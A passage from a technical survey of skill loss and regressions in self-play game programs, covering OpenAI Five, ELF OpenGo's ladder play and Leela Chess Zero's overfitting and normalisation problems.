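Self-play may have left the agent unprepared for split-pushing. Earlier in the project, the agents had tended to stay together in one lane and fight whoever came. A team member said on Reddit that OpenAI Five misjudged how strong a push by all five heroes would be against humans, because it had only played itself. If few past versions split-pushed well, playing a larger share of games against them would not have helped much. AlphaStar's exploiters were meant to find such gaps. OpenAI has not reported that any earlier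 version defended better, so there is no evidence that the agent had forgotten how to defend against split-pushing.

### A skill that may have declined

The closest thing to a report of forgetting concerns wards, which players place on the map to reveal the area around them. Early in the 2018 training, the network used one output to choose where to move and where to place wards, and it often dropped wards in the direction it was walking. The team used surgery to split the output in two. But in the April 2019 Reddit session, a team member writing as FakePsyho was "pretty sure" that the agent had placed wards much better at the Benchmark, eight months earlier.

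No published measurement supports or contradicts this. Another member suggested that the agent dropped several wards in one place to make room for more valuable items. If so, it might still have been able to place them well, and its poor warding would be a faded behaviour. A script controlled when the agent bought wards, so a change to it could also have affected how the agent used them.

OpenAI could have given the August and April agents the same items in the same positions and compared how much useful information their wards revealed. If the later agent did worse even when it had room for its items, it had probably lost some of its skill at placing wards. To test separately whether that skill was still useful, the team could have let the August agent place the April agent's wards and counted the wins.

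## A skill gained, lost and regained in ELF OpenGo

Tian and colleagues tested how well ELF OpenGo handled ladders, a kind of chase that human beginners learn early, on the same set of positions throughout training. The program got better at ladders, got worse each time the developers cut the learning rate, and then improved again. This evidence is firmer than the evidence that OpenAI Five once placed wards better, which rests on one team member's memory.

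### The training run

The main run used 2,000 GPUs to play the games and eight more to train the network. It produced 20 million games and 1.5 million training steps (minibatches) in about 16 days. The search used 1,600 simulations per move. The learning rate was 0.01 for the first 500,000 steps, 0.001 for the next 500,000 and 0.0001 for the rest. The developers also restarted the training system each time they cut the learning rate.

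The main run had no promotion test, so a new model did not have to beat the current one before generating self-play games. The team had started with AlphaGo Zero's procedure, but dropping the test matches let the GPUs produce games more than five times as fast. The matches can also give biased results if the system starts 1,000 games and counts only the first 400 to finish, because short games then carry too much weight.

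Under the faster scheme, a new checkpoint appeared every 10 to 15 minutes while a game took about an hour, so several checkpoints could play successive parts of the same game. Tian and colleagues found that this mixing had a mild effect.

The researchers judged strength using the prototype, an earlier ELF model from April 2018. Nobody can reproduce it because its code changed during training. With about 80,000 simulations per move, the prototype had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. The researchers also used two weaker versions from earlier in the prototype's training, one roughly as strong as an advanced amateur and the other as a typical professional.

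### How a ladder works

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In a ladder, the attacker leaves the group with only one such point. The defender extends onto that point, which gives the group two empty points, but the attacker takes one of them and the defender has to extend again. As this repeats, the stones form a diagonal staircase across the board. At the edge, the defender runs out of room and loses the whole group. But if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already lies on the path, the chased group can connect to it and escape, leaving the attacker with a broken line of weak stones.

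In *How LZ reads out ladders*, forum member xela made two test positions that show the difficulty. In both, White can start a ladder against a single black stone near the lower left corner, and the surrounding stones are the same. The ladder would run towards the upper right corner. In the first position, White has two stones there, so the ladder works and White must start it. In the second, those two stones are black, so the ladder fails and starting it is a mistake. The right move depends on stones about a dozen lines away, and following a ladder across the whole board can mean reading about 60 moves.

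### Why networks and search struggle with ladders

People can read a ladder quickly by following the diagonal and looking for a breaker, because nearly every move is forced. ELF OpenGo's network is convolutional. Each layer combines the information at a point with that of its immediate neighbours, so information travels one point per layer, and a network with 20 blocks of two layers can carry it across a 19-line board. But the network has to learn from examples that a stone far along one diagonal matters in a ladder while most other distant stones don't.

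Tian and colleagues suspect that such networks memorise particular ladder situations. Facebook AI (2019) added in a post about the project that the program probably learns ladders by brute force, with extra training for each additional ladder length.

Later work on Leela Zero only partly supports this. Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, compared 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether a breaker was present. The network typically gave the move that continued the ladder a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Du then took the values of one of the network's 256 parallel channels in the first five blocks from the board with a breaker and inserted them into the calculation for the board without one. This alone produced about 80% of the change. The network evidently had a signal for breakers that it could reuse in many positions, so it had not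 simply memorised whole boards. However, it was much less accurate on ladders with an unusually short or long starting length, and it seems to have a separate signal for each of the four diagonal directions. That looks more like a set of narrow rules than one general rule. The results may also overstate what ELF OpenGo learned, because the Leela Zero network was larger, with 40 blocks.

Search is poorly suited to long forced sequences, which limits how well it can make up for what the network misses. Facebook AI explains that each correct move may be likely even though the whole sequence is not. If the search gives 90% of its simulations at every step to the next ladder move, about 68 of 1,600 simulations get through 30 moves and about three get through 60. With 6,400 simulations, the numbers are about 270 and 12. The search also has to repeat this work in every variation that leaves the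 ladder on the board.

### The ladder test

Tian and colleagues collected 100 games with ladders from CGOS, a public server for Go programs where they had run the prototype. From each game, they took the position that decided the ladder and rotated and mirrored it to get eight versions. They then measured how often checkpoints from throughout the training run chose a mistaken move.

The mistakes generally became rarer while the learning rate stayed the same. After each cut to the learning rate, they became more common, and then the program recovered. It still made mistakes late in training. Using 6,400 simulations per move instead of 1,600 generally helped but did not eliminate the mistakes.

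Every checkpoint faced the same positions, so an easier or harder selection cannot explain the changes. The sample is still limited, because eight versions of one position are not eight independent tests and all the games came from one server. The researchers describe the set as difficult, so its mistake rate is probably higher than for ladders in ordinary games. The learning rate fell only twice, so only two events support the link between cuts and lost skill.

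Go players tried the final model as soon as it came out. In *Elf OpenGo paper released*, a forum thread from February 2019, a member called Uberdude checked a professional game in which a ladder worked. An earlier ELF release favored running from the ladder, which is a bad mistake. The final model briefly favored the same move but no longer did after a few thousand simulations. Uberdude thought it might still choose to run at around 1,600 simulations. One position proves little, but the result is consistent with the test, which also showed that the skill had improved but remained incomplete.

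### Swings in overall strength

ELF OpenGo's win rate against all three fixed opponents rose overall during the training run. It matched the full prototype after about 1 million steps and won 60% of games against it at the end. Its results swung widely, even against the weaker opponents, and Tian and colleagues were surprised that the swings did not shrink when the learning rate fell.

Some of the swings may be noise in the measurements. The paper does not give the number of games behind each win rate. If each was measured over 100 games, two equally strong checkpoints would differ by more than ten percentage points about one time in six. This would be true at any learning rate, which would explain why the swings stayed the same size. The noise explanation could be tested by checking whether the dips occur at the same checkpoints against all three opponents, as they should if the model really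 lost strength but would be unlikely to if they were noise.

After comparing models with one another, the developers chose the one from step 1.29 million as their final model instead of the last checkpoint. They rated it about 150 Elo points above the prototype, which corresponds to a win rate of 70%. The network at the end of the run won only 60% against the prototype, a lead of about 70 points. These figures suggest that the network lost about 80 points over the last 210,000 steps, but I would not rely much on that figure, because the best of many noisy results is usually partly due to luck.

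Two other measurements changed little while strength went up and down. The network's agreement with the moves of human professionals levelled off at about 46% by step 125,000, less than a tenth of the way through training. Moves 61–120 and 121–180 improved at almost the same rate, although the researchers had expected the network to learn the endgame first, because the result of a game is clearest there. Only the first 60 moves lagged, partly because of early overfitting.

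### A decline that self-play Elo hid

Tian and colleagues also ran a round-robin among about 30 checkpoints, one from every 50,000 steps. They used the results to calculate Nash-averaged ratings, which measure each checkpoint against an equilibrium mixture of the whole group. These ratings fell noticeably between steps 300,000 and 400,000. The self-play Elo ratings of the same checkpoints did not show the decline.

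As an invented example, suppose the checkpoint at step 350,000 wins 52% of its games against the one at step 300,000, so self-play Elo rises by 14 points. If the older checkpoint wins 2% of its games against the equilibrium mixture and the newer one wins only 1%, the Nash-averaged rating falls from −3.9 to −4.6 in log-odds.

The example also shows a weakness of the method. The mixture probably consists of late, strong checkpoints, which beat early ones nearly every time. In a match of 100 games, the difference between two wins and one is mostly luck, but it appears as a large drop in log-odds. The paper does not report how many games each pair played, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

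The decline came while the learning rate was still at its first value, when ladder play was generally improving. The model lost ladder skill later, after the learning rate cuts at steps 500,000 and 1 million, so a single explanation is unlikely to cover both.

### Possible causes

If the network memorises ladders, that would help to explain why it never fully masters them, but not why it gets worse at them after a cut in the learning rate. Tian and colleagues offer no specific explanation for this decline. They also did not test memorisation directly, for example by training on ladders of some lengths and testing on others.

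They suggested that the games lacked variety only when discussing the extra 500,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. They thought a larger store of games might keep training stable at such low rates, but they do not report trying one.

The evidence on the normalisation statistics is better. The network rescales its internal values by their average and spread. It takes these from the current sample during training, but uses stored running averages during play. If the parameters change faster than the stored averages, the averages become outdated and the network plays worse than it should. The developers replaced them with fresh averages over 50 samples after every 1,000 training steps, and performance became better and more consistent. A program can therefore play worse even when its parameters haven't got worse. But the developers present the new method as part of ELF OpenGo's training,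 so outdated averages probably don't explain the swings that remained.

A general shortage of new games is also unlikely to be the cause. When the team tested the supply of new games, training suffered below about ten games per step, and the main run averaged about 13.

However, a temporary shortage is possible because training restarted with each cut in the learning rate. The system could begin training with as few as 10,000 games in a store built for 500,000, and the developers warn that a network starting on very few games quickly overfits. They do not say whether the old games were kept after the restarts. If the store was empty each time, it would have taken nearly 40,000 steps to refill, and the shortage might have affected rare situations such as ladders most. The loss of skill would then be due to the restart rather than the lower learning rate.

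Leela Zero suggests another possibility. xela gave seven of its networks 2,000 simulations each on the position in which White should not start the ladder:

| Network | Blocks | Policy probability of starting the ladder | Simulations spent on it | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 29% | 239 | Avoids the ladder |
| 57 | 5 | 57% | 494 | Avoids the ladder |
| 91 | 6 | 54% | 494 | Avoids the ladder |
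| 116 | 10 | 47% | 1,852 | Starts the ladder |
| 157 | 15 | 93% | 1,983 | Starts the ladder |
| 173 | 20 | 82% | 1,943 | Starts the ladder |
| 258 | 40 | 3% | 4 | Avoids the ladder |

The early networks found the right answer by searching. Network 116 searched the ladder only partway, stopping before the breaker because it wrongly evaluated the position as winning for White. Network 258 immediately evaluated the ladder as failing. A single position, tested on networks of different sizes, does not show a general loss of skill between networks 91 and 116.

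Something similar could have happened in ELF OpenGo if each cut in the learning rate made the policy more confident before it became more accurate. The improvement with 6,400 simulations is consistent with this explanation, but also with most others.

Facebook AI released the 20 million games and 1,500 intermediate models, so other researchers could test these ideas. Starting from the checkpoint at step 500,000, they could train one copy with a lower learning rate and a full store, another with the old rate and an empty store, and a third with neither change. Running the ladder test on each copy would show which change harms ladder play. They could also check whether the policy's probabilities on the ladder positions become more extreme after a learning-rate cut.

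### Forgetting and regression without a known cycle

The ladder result fits the definition of forgetting. Earlier checkpoints handled the same positions better than later ones, and the skill was still useful, because the positions came from decisive moments in real games. The prototype won all its games against professionals, but its estimated chance of winning sometimes dropped suddenly because of weaknesses such as ladders. The skill later came back, but the definition does not require a loss to be permanent.

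The decline between steps 300,000 and 400,000 is a regression, subject to the reservation about its size. Without a test of particular skills from that period, it is impossible to tell what, if anything, the network had lost.

Neither result establishes a strategy cycle. The tournament among the 30 checkpoints could have revealed one, but the paper reports the ratings, not the 435 individual results.

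Ladders may also have become rare in self-play, leaving the network fewer examples to learn from. Du believes that players almost never play them out in real games, and xela suspects that strong networks rarely start bad ones in self-play. But this would more likely cause a gradual loss than a setback after each cut, and the paper does not count ladders in the training games.

### Ladders in later Go programs

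Leela Zero's developers kept to the principle of giving the network no Go knowledge beyond the rules, and relied on larger networks. The larger networks helped, as network 258 shows, but a user in *Leela Zero progress thread*, a discussion on another Go site, reported that ladders still sometimes ruined games for the 40-block networks. Another user, ez4u, found an example with network 266. White had started a working ladder, and Black answered with a distant stone that broke it. Leela Zero replied next to that stone without repairing the ladder. After 1.3 million simulations, it had examined Black's escape only three times. A 15-block KataGo network handled the same position correctly within 252 simulations.

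KataGo has an advantage here because ordinary code works out the ladders and passes the results to the network. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) lists four such inputs. Three mark the stones that a ladder can capture now, could capture one turn ago and could capture two turns ago. The fourth marks moves that catch the opponent in a ladder. This was a return to an older practice, since AlphaGo Master, a predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, had also received ladder information.

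In a two-day experiment, a version of KataGo without its Go-specific features was 161 Elo points weaker, and KataGo reached that version's level about 1.55 times as fast. Wu removed several features together, including counts of the empty points next to each group, so the experiment doesn't show how much the ladder inputs contributed. The ladder inputs may also make the network less likely to examine the rare positions in which a ladder fails but chasing the stones is still correct.

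Changing the network's design is a more general solution. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) replaced some convolutional blocks with transformer blocks, in which every point can draw directly on information from every other point. They trained a ten-block network of each kind on human games, froze it, and added a small output that learned to predict whether a ladder would succeed. On 166,500 new ladders, the convolutional network predicted correctly 59% of the time and the mixed network 80%. Half the ladders in the collection worked, so 59% is not much better than guessing, although the researchers counted uncertain answers as wrong.

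This supports the view that convolutional networks are badly suited to ladders, although the mixed network still got one in five wrong. Ju and colleagues tested only finished networks that had not learned by self-play, so their result does not show whether transformer blocks would have prevented the setbacks in ELF OpenGo.

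## Losses of strength in Leela Chess Zero

Unlike ELF OpenGo, which trained on one company's machines, the chess program Leela Chess Zero has trained with the help of volunteers since 2018. Their graphics cards play the games and send them to a central server, which uses them to train new networks, numbered in order. The developers discuss their problems in public and outsiders test the networks against other chess engines, so the project's regressions are unusually well documented. There is much less evidence about their causes, because the developers often changed several things at once and lacked the resources to repeat a run.

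### The 50-Elo rule

The project first used AlphaGo Zero's promotion test, which required a new network to score 55% against the current one. Leela Zero kept this rule, but Gary Linscott relaxed it for Leela Chess Zero on 29 March 2018, in *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now*. The server then accepted any network that was no more than 50 Elo points weaker in its match, or a score of about 43%.

A contributor called jkiliani gave two reasons for the change. A slightly negative result may be noise, so the new network may not be weaker. Frequent replacement also lets training react sooner to the consequences of its latest changes, which should help it escape local optima (states that no small change improves, though much better ones exist). A network with a serious bug would still fail the test, as would a badly overfitted one, which jkiliani thought network 58 had probably been.

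Other forum members objected that small losses add up. One of them, GK, pointed out that three of the four candidates after network 69 had passed with results of −46, −28 and −18, a total loss of 92 points, although the rule would have rejected a single network with a result of −56. GK wanted to accept only networks with a positive result. Michel Van den Bergh answered that this would not guarantee progress either. If all the networks were equally strong, half of them would win their matches by luck, and the rating would keep rising even though the program was not improving.

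Each match had at least 500 games. With 500 games and few draws, the result has a standard deviation of about 15 Elo points. An equally strong network would therefore almost never fail the test, and one that was 30 points weaker would pass nine times out of ten. The rule could stop a sudden large drop in strength but not a gradual decline. The matches were even less informative in practice because the two networks usually played the same opening repeatedly, as Linscott acknowledged.

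There may not have been a gradual decline. The project's graph showed network 92 as 130 points weaker than network 83, but the graph added up the results of successive matches, and in a direct match network 92 was 20 points ahead. Another member then played network 94 against network 83 from varied openings, and after 64 games the newer network was about 40 points behind. Chance could explain the result of either direct match.

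On 7 April a user asked why the project was using network 102, which had lost to network 101 by more than 100 points. Linscott replied that the limit was now 150 points. By mid-May the project accepted every network, according to CMCanavessi, a regular tester, in the forum thread *LCZero* (2018).

The evidence is better for a regression later in April, soon after the project moved to a larger network. Kai Laskos, who tested the networks on an ordinary processor with short thinking times, found network 140 more than 100 Elo points weaker than network 124, despite over a million new games. CMCanavessi's tests also showed a significant decline. jkiliani, in *LCZero*, suspected the training procedure, including the practice of always promoting new networks, the number of training steps, and a learning rate that went up and down in cycles. Nobody reported an experiment that varied these one at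 a time.

The testers soon disagreed again. Laskos saw no real progress between networks 160 and 173, a period of 700,000 games. Another member's score against the engine Laser 1.0 rose from 38% with network 160 to 55% with network 170, but the samples were only 21 and 62 games.

### The decline of May 2018

The next loss of strength began around 3 May, the day the project released version 0.8 of its program. A week later, in a forum thread that Flesher (2018) opened under the title *Lczero stalled in progress?*, Albert Silver described a position in which White could capture Black's queen for nothing. Successive networks gave the capture these policy probabilities:

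| Network | Probability of capturing the queen |
|---|---|
| 242 | 91.7% |
| 243 | 17.8% |
| 244 | 14.4% |
| 245 | 0.8% |

The networks receive the last few positions of the game as well as the current one. Without this history, the program found the capture. So it could still take a free queen in general, but something about the preceding moves now prevented it from doing so. This fits the definition of forgetting, since network 242 could do something useful that network 245 couldn't, although the evidence is only one position.

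The program's test results declined in tactics but improved in openings. Laskos (2018), in *LCZero*, tested networks 227 and 258 on two sets of positions. The later network solved 110 of 300 tactical problems, down from 120, and found 111 good opening moves out of 200, up from 98. Both changes are small enough to be partly luck. Against another engine, network 261 was slightly stronger than network 227, though several testers thought the best networks were in between, from 231 to 236.

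The developers listed their suspects in Leela Chess Zero's *Large Elo fluctuations starting from ID253* (2018), which takes its title from the network at which the problem showed up in the ratings. The main ones were:

- **Unused inputs.** The network receives the board as a stack of grids. One of these counts the moves since the last capture or pawn move, because a player can claim a draw after 50 such moves, and another contains only ones. Both had values during training, but the playing program did not fill them in.
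- **Search constants.** Version 0.8 had lowered c, the exploration constant, from 0.85 to 0.6. The developers also suspected a setting called FPU reduction, which lowers the value that the search assumes for moves it hasn't tried.
- **The learning rate.** The server trained each network at 0.001 and then 0.0005, which may have been too high.
- **Overfitting.** The server seemed to draw too many training positions from the same games, and it mixed them too little.

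They then tried one repair after another:

| Repair | Effect on the self-play rating |
|---|---|
| Fill in the two inputs (version 0.10, around network 271) | Rose for one round of training, then fell |
| Lower the learning rates to 0.0005 and 0.0001 | Rose a little for a few rounds, then fell |
| Reduce the weight of the value error to 0.25 (around network 287) | Rose at once and was still helping four rounds later |

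The developers also switched off FPU reduction in the training games, but did not report its effect separately. They had not yet restored the old value of c.

### Fourteen lessons from each position

The suspicion of overfitting came from comparing the number of positions volunteers generated with the number used in training. Volunteers produced about 160,000 games a day, with about 135 positions per game. The server trained about six networks a day, each for 50,000 steps of 1,024 positions.

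new positions per day = 160,000 × 135 = 21.6 million

training samples per day = 6 × 50,000 × 1,024 = 307.2 million

samples per new position = 307.2 / 21.6 = 14.2

The network trained on each position about 14 times on average. The developers thought the right number was one or slightly less. By the same calculation, AlphaGo Zero used each position about twice, assuming its games lasted about 150 moves.

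Repetition probably harms the value output more than the policy output. Each position in a game has its own search result for the policy to learn, but all 135 positions share one final result. A network that sees the same game often enough can memorise that result, which reduces the training error without improving its judgement of new positions. The repair reduced the benefit of memorising by cutting the weight of the value error from 1, as in AlphaZero's error formula, to a quarter.

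Leela Chess Zero's developers concluded that overfitting was the largest cause of the decline, and the timing supports them. The two unfilled inputs dated from version 0.5, well before the decline began, and filling them did not stop it. The rating began to rise as soon as the developers reduced the weight of the value error. Their graphs of training errors and analysis of individual positions also supported their conclusion.

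The turn in the rating shows that something was wrong with how the value output learned. It is weaker evidence that repetition was the cause, because a smaller weight would also reduce the harm from other faults in the value training, such as poor mixing of the games. The two earlier repairs had also raised the rating briefly. Training on each position only once, with the weight unchanged, would have tested the effect of repetition more directly.

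Overfitting also doesn't explain why the decline started when it did, since the server had presumably been reusing positions for some time. Another poster in Flesher's thread, noobpwnftw, suggested that the networks had been overfitted all along and that small changes had exposed it.

At one stage, the developers tried restarting from an earlier checkpoint with the new games to see whether the value output was overfitted. The developer Error323 wanted to return to the last strong network with a sound value output and copy DeepMind's settings as closely as possible. On 19 May the developers decided against a rollback. They planned instead to have the server wait for 100,000 to 500,000 new games before training the next network, and to separate the training games properly from the test games. With the same number of training steps, there would still have been 3.8 samples per position after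 a wait of 100,000 games, or 0.76 after 500,000.

The networks numbered in the 300s gained a lot of strength, as Dubslow recalled in *Dubslow's analysis of Test 10 problems* that July.

### Test10 and the case for overfitting

By then the project was also training a much larger network from scratch, in a run called test10. Earlier runs had divided the learning rate by three about every 20 networks. According to a post in the thread *Something goes wrong with lc0 since yesterday?*, test10 made fewer cuts, each by a factor of ten, as the developers believed DeepMind had done. After the first cut, the network improved for perhaps another 15 or 20 versions. By Dubslow's account, it then stopped improving and began to decline.

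Dubslow again blamed overfitting, this time with better data, because the server now set aside some games for testing and never trained on them. A network that predicts the results of its training games much better than those of the test games has memorised some of the training games. In test10, a gap between the two opened around step 120,000, near network 10010, almost at the beginning of the run, and widened after the learning rate was cut.

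Within each round, the training error jumped when new games arrived, then fell steeply as the network trained on them. Meanwhile, the test error tended to rise, though it was noisy. The new games were not very different from the old ones, so a network that had learned general rules should have handled them better from the start.

Dubslow argued that the overfitting had done harm throughout the run, hidden by the general growth in strength, until the cut in the learning rate made it worse. Dubslow then worked out how often the server used each position, from the batch size, the training steps per network, the new games per network and an average of 84 positions per game:

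| Setting | Calculation | Samples per position |
|---|---|---|
| Before July's adjustment | 4,096 × 1,250 / (60,000 × 84) | 1.016 |
| After a small reduction | 4,096 × 1,250 / (80,000 × 84) | 0.762 |
| Proposed | 4,096 × 2,000 / (200,000 × 84) | 0.488 |

Consecutive positions in a game differ by one move, so a network that trains on both learns little more than it would from one. Dubslow therefore thought that even one sample per position was close to the limit. The proposed test was to lower the rate to about 0.5 samples per position and watch the next five to ten networks, which would take about a day. If overuse of positions was a major cause, the jumps and falls in the training error should become smaller. The developers could then temporarily cut the weight of the value error to 0.25, as in May, to recover the lost strength.

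It is unclear whether anyone carried out the test. The project's August posts about the end of test10 and the start of the next run do not mention it. *Test10 learning rate has been lowered* (crem, 2018) instead announced a final reduction of the learning rate to 0.0002.

The gap between the two errors is good evidence that the network was overfitting, but not that overfitting caused the decline, because the gap had existed while the network was improving quickly. It had also appeared at about one sample per position, the rate the developers had considered ideal in May. Either that rate was still too high, as Dubslow believed, or something else was causing the overfitting.

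The decline itself is also in doubt. On the day of Dubslow's analysis, Laskos reported in the same forum thread that network 10136 seemed to be the strongest of test10 so far, although its lead was within the margin of error. Later networks were much stronger. A user known as ovi...@gmail.com (2018), in *How to follow test20 experiment*, collected test10's record ratings from a list of games against other engines:

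| Learning rate | Best rating reached |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,866 |
| 0.02 | 3,250 |
| 0.002 | 3,420 |
| 0.0002 | 3,488 |

These figures include only networks that broke the previous record, so they cannot show a decline between records. But the trouble in July occurred during the second stage, which still ended almost 400 points above the first, so test10 soon regained any strength it had lost.

In May, the developers fixed a fault in the input that counts moves towards the 50-move rule. That summer, according to the Leela Chess Zero blog, they found that the count was also in the wrong place in the training data, so Test10's networks had trained without it. Test10 still produced the project's strongest networks of 2018, so a training bug does not always show up as a regression.

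### Test20's troubled start

The developers ended test10 at the end of August and began again from random games with test20. Leela Chess Zero's *Training run reset* (2018) lists the changes, which included:

- a search constant c of 5, compared with about 1.2 in test10
- corrections to the 50-move input, to the reuse of stored network evaluations and to the detection of repeated positions
- about 40 new networks a day, compared with four at the start of test10
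- larger batches and a different form of normalisation, both meant to reduce overfitting
- a resignation threshold that changed during training

During test20's initial training, the value error jumped when it should have dropped suddenly. The volunteers' machines had no games to play while the developers looked for the cause. After more than a day and some changes to the training settings, the error fell as expected. The developers had considered going back to test10 but continued with test20, which they expected to overtake the older run in six to seven weeks.

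By 11 September, after about 12 million games, test20 was rated about 2,500, while test10 had reached about 3,100 after the same number of games. ovi...@gmail.com, who followed the developers' discussions but claimed no expertise, thought the main reason was test20's higher search constant. A higher constant makes the search examine more moves in less depth, which was supposed to slow learning at first but allow a higher final strength.

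To save time, the program resigns training games when its evaluation falls below a threshold. Each time the developers adjusted this threshold, the self-play rating became unstable and the network needed time to recover. This was one reason they delayed the first cut in the learning rate.

Test20 improved quickly after its learning rate was cut from 0.2 to 0.02. On one rating list, ratings rose from 2,491 points for network 20460 to 2,887 for network 20520. A second list, with different hardware and thinking times, showed a gain of about 215 points over a similar period. ovi...@gmail.com explained that at the high rate each update changed the network so much that it learned and forgot easily. Nobody tested particular skills before and after the cut, so the gain doesn't show that the network had been forgetting anything. Its parameters may just have settled closer to good values. In ELF OpenGo,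 by contrast, ladder play became worse after each learning rate cut.

Test20 progressed slowly compared with another run. This was not a regression, which would mean becoming weaker than its own earlier networks. The comparison also cannot show whether the search constant caused the slow progress, because so much else had changed.

Test20 disappointed the developers, and a further run, test30, also lagged behind test10. In November, Laskos's *2900 Elo points progress, 10 million games, 330 nets* compared two test30 networks that were 328 versions apart. The older one scored 32% against Stockfish 10, the leading conventional chess engine, and the newer one 36%, a difference well within the margin of error. A late test10 network scored 52%.

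In the same thread, crem wrote that the project had failed to match AlphaZero with the same number of training games, 44 million, and that the developers did not know why. There was probably a bug, but they might also have chosen the wrong search constants, shuffled the games badly or released new networks too rarely. Small experiments were the only reliable way to find out, but the project had no convenient way to run them, and a change to the engine took weeks to reach the volunteers. In the meantime, the developers started full-size runs with guessed settings.

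The following month, a fall in test30's self-play rating after a cut in the learning rate caused another alarm. Users replying to Vassilis (2018), in *Why Leela's performance is dropping again ?*, said that the self-play rating was a poor guide to strength. One of them tested networks from before and after the cut against Stockfish 10, and both scored 44%. He played only about eight games with each, enough to rule out a collapse but not a moderate loss of strength. The self-play rating rose again by 74 points within a day or so.

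### Two faults in test40

Test40 began in mid-February 2019. A month later, killrducky (2019) reported in *Test40 update* two faults discovered at the time of the second learning-rate cut. Both involved batch normalisation, the rescaling step whose outdated averages had weakened ELF OpenGo. After rescaling its internal values, the network multiplies each one by a learned factor called gamma and adds a learned offset.

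The first fault was in the playing program, which handled negative gammas incorrectly. Nobody had noticed because most networks had none. After the cut, many of test40's networks had them, and these networks played erratically and lost 100 Elo points or more. By then the project had reinstated a promotion test, which rejected these networks and so kept them from generating more bad training games. The developers corrected the program in version 0.21.0.

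A promotion test is well suited to detecting this kind of failure. A loss of 100 Elo points corresponds to a score of 36%, which is easy to distinguish from 50% in a few hundred games. The affected networks measured weaker because the program was calculating incorrectly with their parameters. The parameters themselves were usable, and the networks had lost nothing learned in training.

The second fault involved promotion, in which a pawn that reaches the last rank becomes a stronger piece, usually a queen. When a pawn could promote either by moving straight ahead or by capturing a piece diagonally, test40 put nearly all its policy probability on the capture. It blundered in many games because its search never examined the opponent's option to promote straight ahead.

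The search could not correct the mistake, because its exploration term is proportional to the policy probability. If that probability is 0.0001, the term is at most 0.003 × c after 800 simulations. The search simulates a move with such a low probability only if nearly every alternative looks much worse. The random noise in training games would not help much, because the program adds it only when choosing its own next move, and the overlooked move was often the opponent's reply.

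The developers first tried to keep the gammas small, but this worked slowly. Starting with network 41546, they used batch renormalisation, a variant of batch normalisation meant to bring all the normalisation values closer to those the network uses during play. This quickly fixed the promotion problem. killrducky cautioned that it was too early to call the solution final and that the new method added settings that needed tuning, especially early in a run.

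The quick recovery is good evidence that normalisation was involved. The evidence that the blind spot was a case of forgetting is weaker, because killrducky writes that test40 "developed" it but gives no results from earlier networks on the same positions. A promotion test might well miss such a fault, since two successive networks with the same blind spot rarely exploit it against each other. killrducky credits the test only with catching the negative gammas.

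Neither fault ruined the test40 run. In the post, killrducky judged test40 to be close to test30 in strength and possibly already ahead. A contributor developed test40 further, and the resulting network won the fifteenth season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main tournament for chess programs.

### A proposal to prevent cycles

None of these episodes proved that strategy cycles occurred, but some people in the project suspected that they did. In November 2018, MindMeNot (2018) asked in *Possible to SWA the last few test10 networks?* whether anyone had averaged the parameters of test10's final networks. Someone replied that averaging might cancel out a rock-paper-scissors effect among the networks, and guessed that it would work best if the average covered exactly the networks whose games were in the training store. The same person also proposed looking for a cycle by plotting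 how successive networks evaluated the starting position.

Such a plot could show regular swings in the network's output, but not whether an old network beat a new one. An improvement from averaging would not prove a cycle either, just as it did not for the Generals.io agent.

In June 2019, crem proposed in Leela Chess Zero's *What's going on with training!* that different generations of the network play each other in training games, instead of the same network playing both sides. crem wrote that this would "prevent rock-paper-scissors sequences". It would also make separate test matches unnecessary, because the training games, which far outnumbered test games, would serve the same purpose.

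The second advantage is more certain. With enough games between generations, the developers could have filled in a payoff table without extra computing time and seen any cycle in it directly. Whether the scheme prevented cycles would depend on how old the opponents were. Playing against only the previous version would not stop a cycle, so the project would have had to include much older networks. These are weaker, and the newest network might have learned less from them.

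The post doesn't report a cycle, and it lists the idea among changes that were possible but unlikely, especially at the beginning of test60, the next large run. There is no clear evidence that the project adopted it. A December 2025 version of Leela Chess Zero's *Networks and Runs* says only that self-play games start using a new network once it comes out. This fits the old method but doesn't rule out an experiment with mixed generations.

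By the time of the proposal, the project had begun the small experiments that crem wanted, a series of short runs that tested ideas on networks with 10 blocks instead of 20. One run, test53, removed all randomness from the endgame and was clearly weaker than the run before it. Of the first four runs, only test50 was stronger than the baseline, and it combined four changes, so the project could not always tell from these runs which change was responsible.

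### Training in 2025 and 2026

Leela Chess Zero still uses self-play for its official runs, but its strongest networks come from contributors who train new networks on the games from those runs, without generating any games of their own. *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), a study of Leela's endgame play, already distinguished these stronger networks from the self-play ones.

A regression does more harm in an official Leela Chess Zero run than in a contributed one. An official run can take half a year, and a weak network produces weak games for its successors to train on. A contributed run, which trains a network on games from official runs, takes one or two weeks and can use the games in any order or leave out bad periods. Its network only has to play well, whereas a self-play network also has to produce useful training games. As of December 2025, the project's main competition network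 was a version of BT4, which contributors had trained on games from the official run test80.

Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that BT4, a transformer, is 270 Elo points stronger than the project's best convolutional network when both play without search. In the forum thread *BT5-1024x15x32h-rpe-swa-2647500.pb.gz* (2025), one member said that many tests had found a successor, BT5, weaker than BT4 for the same amount of search, though better at choosing moves without it. The same member claimed that BT5's learning rate had fallen too early and that the network had already learned all it could from test80's games.

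The developers have since tried to return BT4 to self-play. *Lc0 Status Update* (Jung, 2026) relays their April 2026 report that they had rewritten the training software and run several experiments in which BT4 generated its own games. In some of these, they reset parts of the network and retrained them. Every attempt only brought the network back to its previous strength. This is a plateau rather than a regression, and the report gives no cause.

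Training had also suffered interruptions since January. A storage server went offline during a data centre move, and copying of its contents stopped at about 30%. It was unclear whether the rest could be recovered. The developers were preparing a self-updating program for volunteers, because the last major change, in 2021, had required everyone to switch together. They were also considering a collection of blunders that the system would analyse automatically.

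## Plateaus and a false alarm in Leela Zero

Leela Zero, the Go project whose software Leela Chess Zero adapted, kept a strict promotion test, so its rating seldom fell but often stayed flat. In the project's introductory notes, the developers describe the program as a fairly faithful copy of AlphaGo Zero. They estimate that recomputing AlphaGo Zero's network would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, so they asked the public to share the work.

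### Why the rating rises in steps

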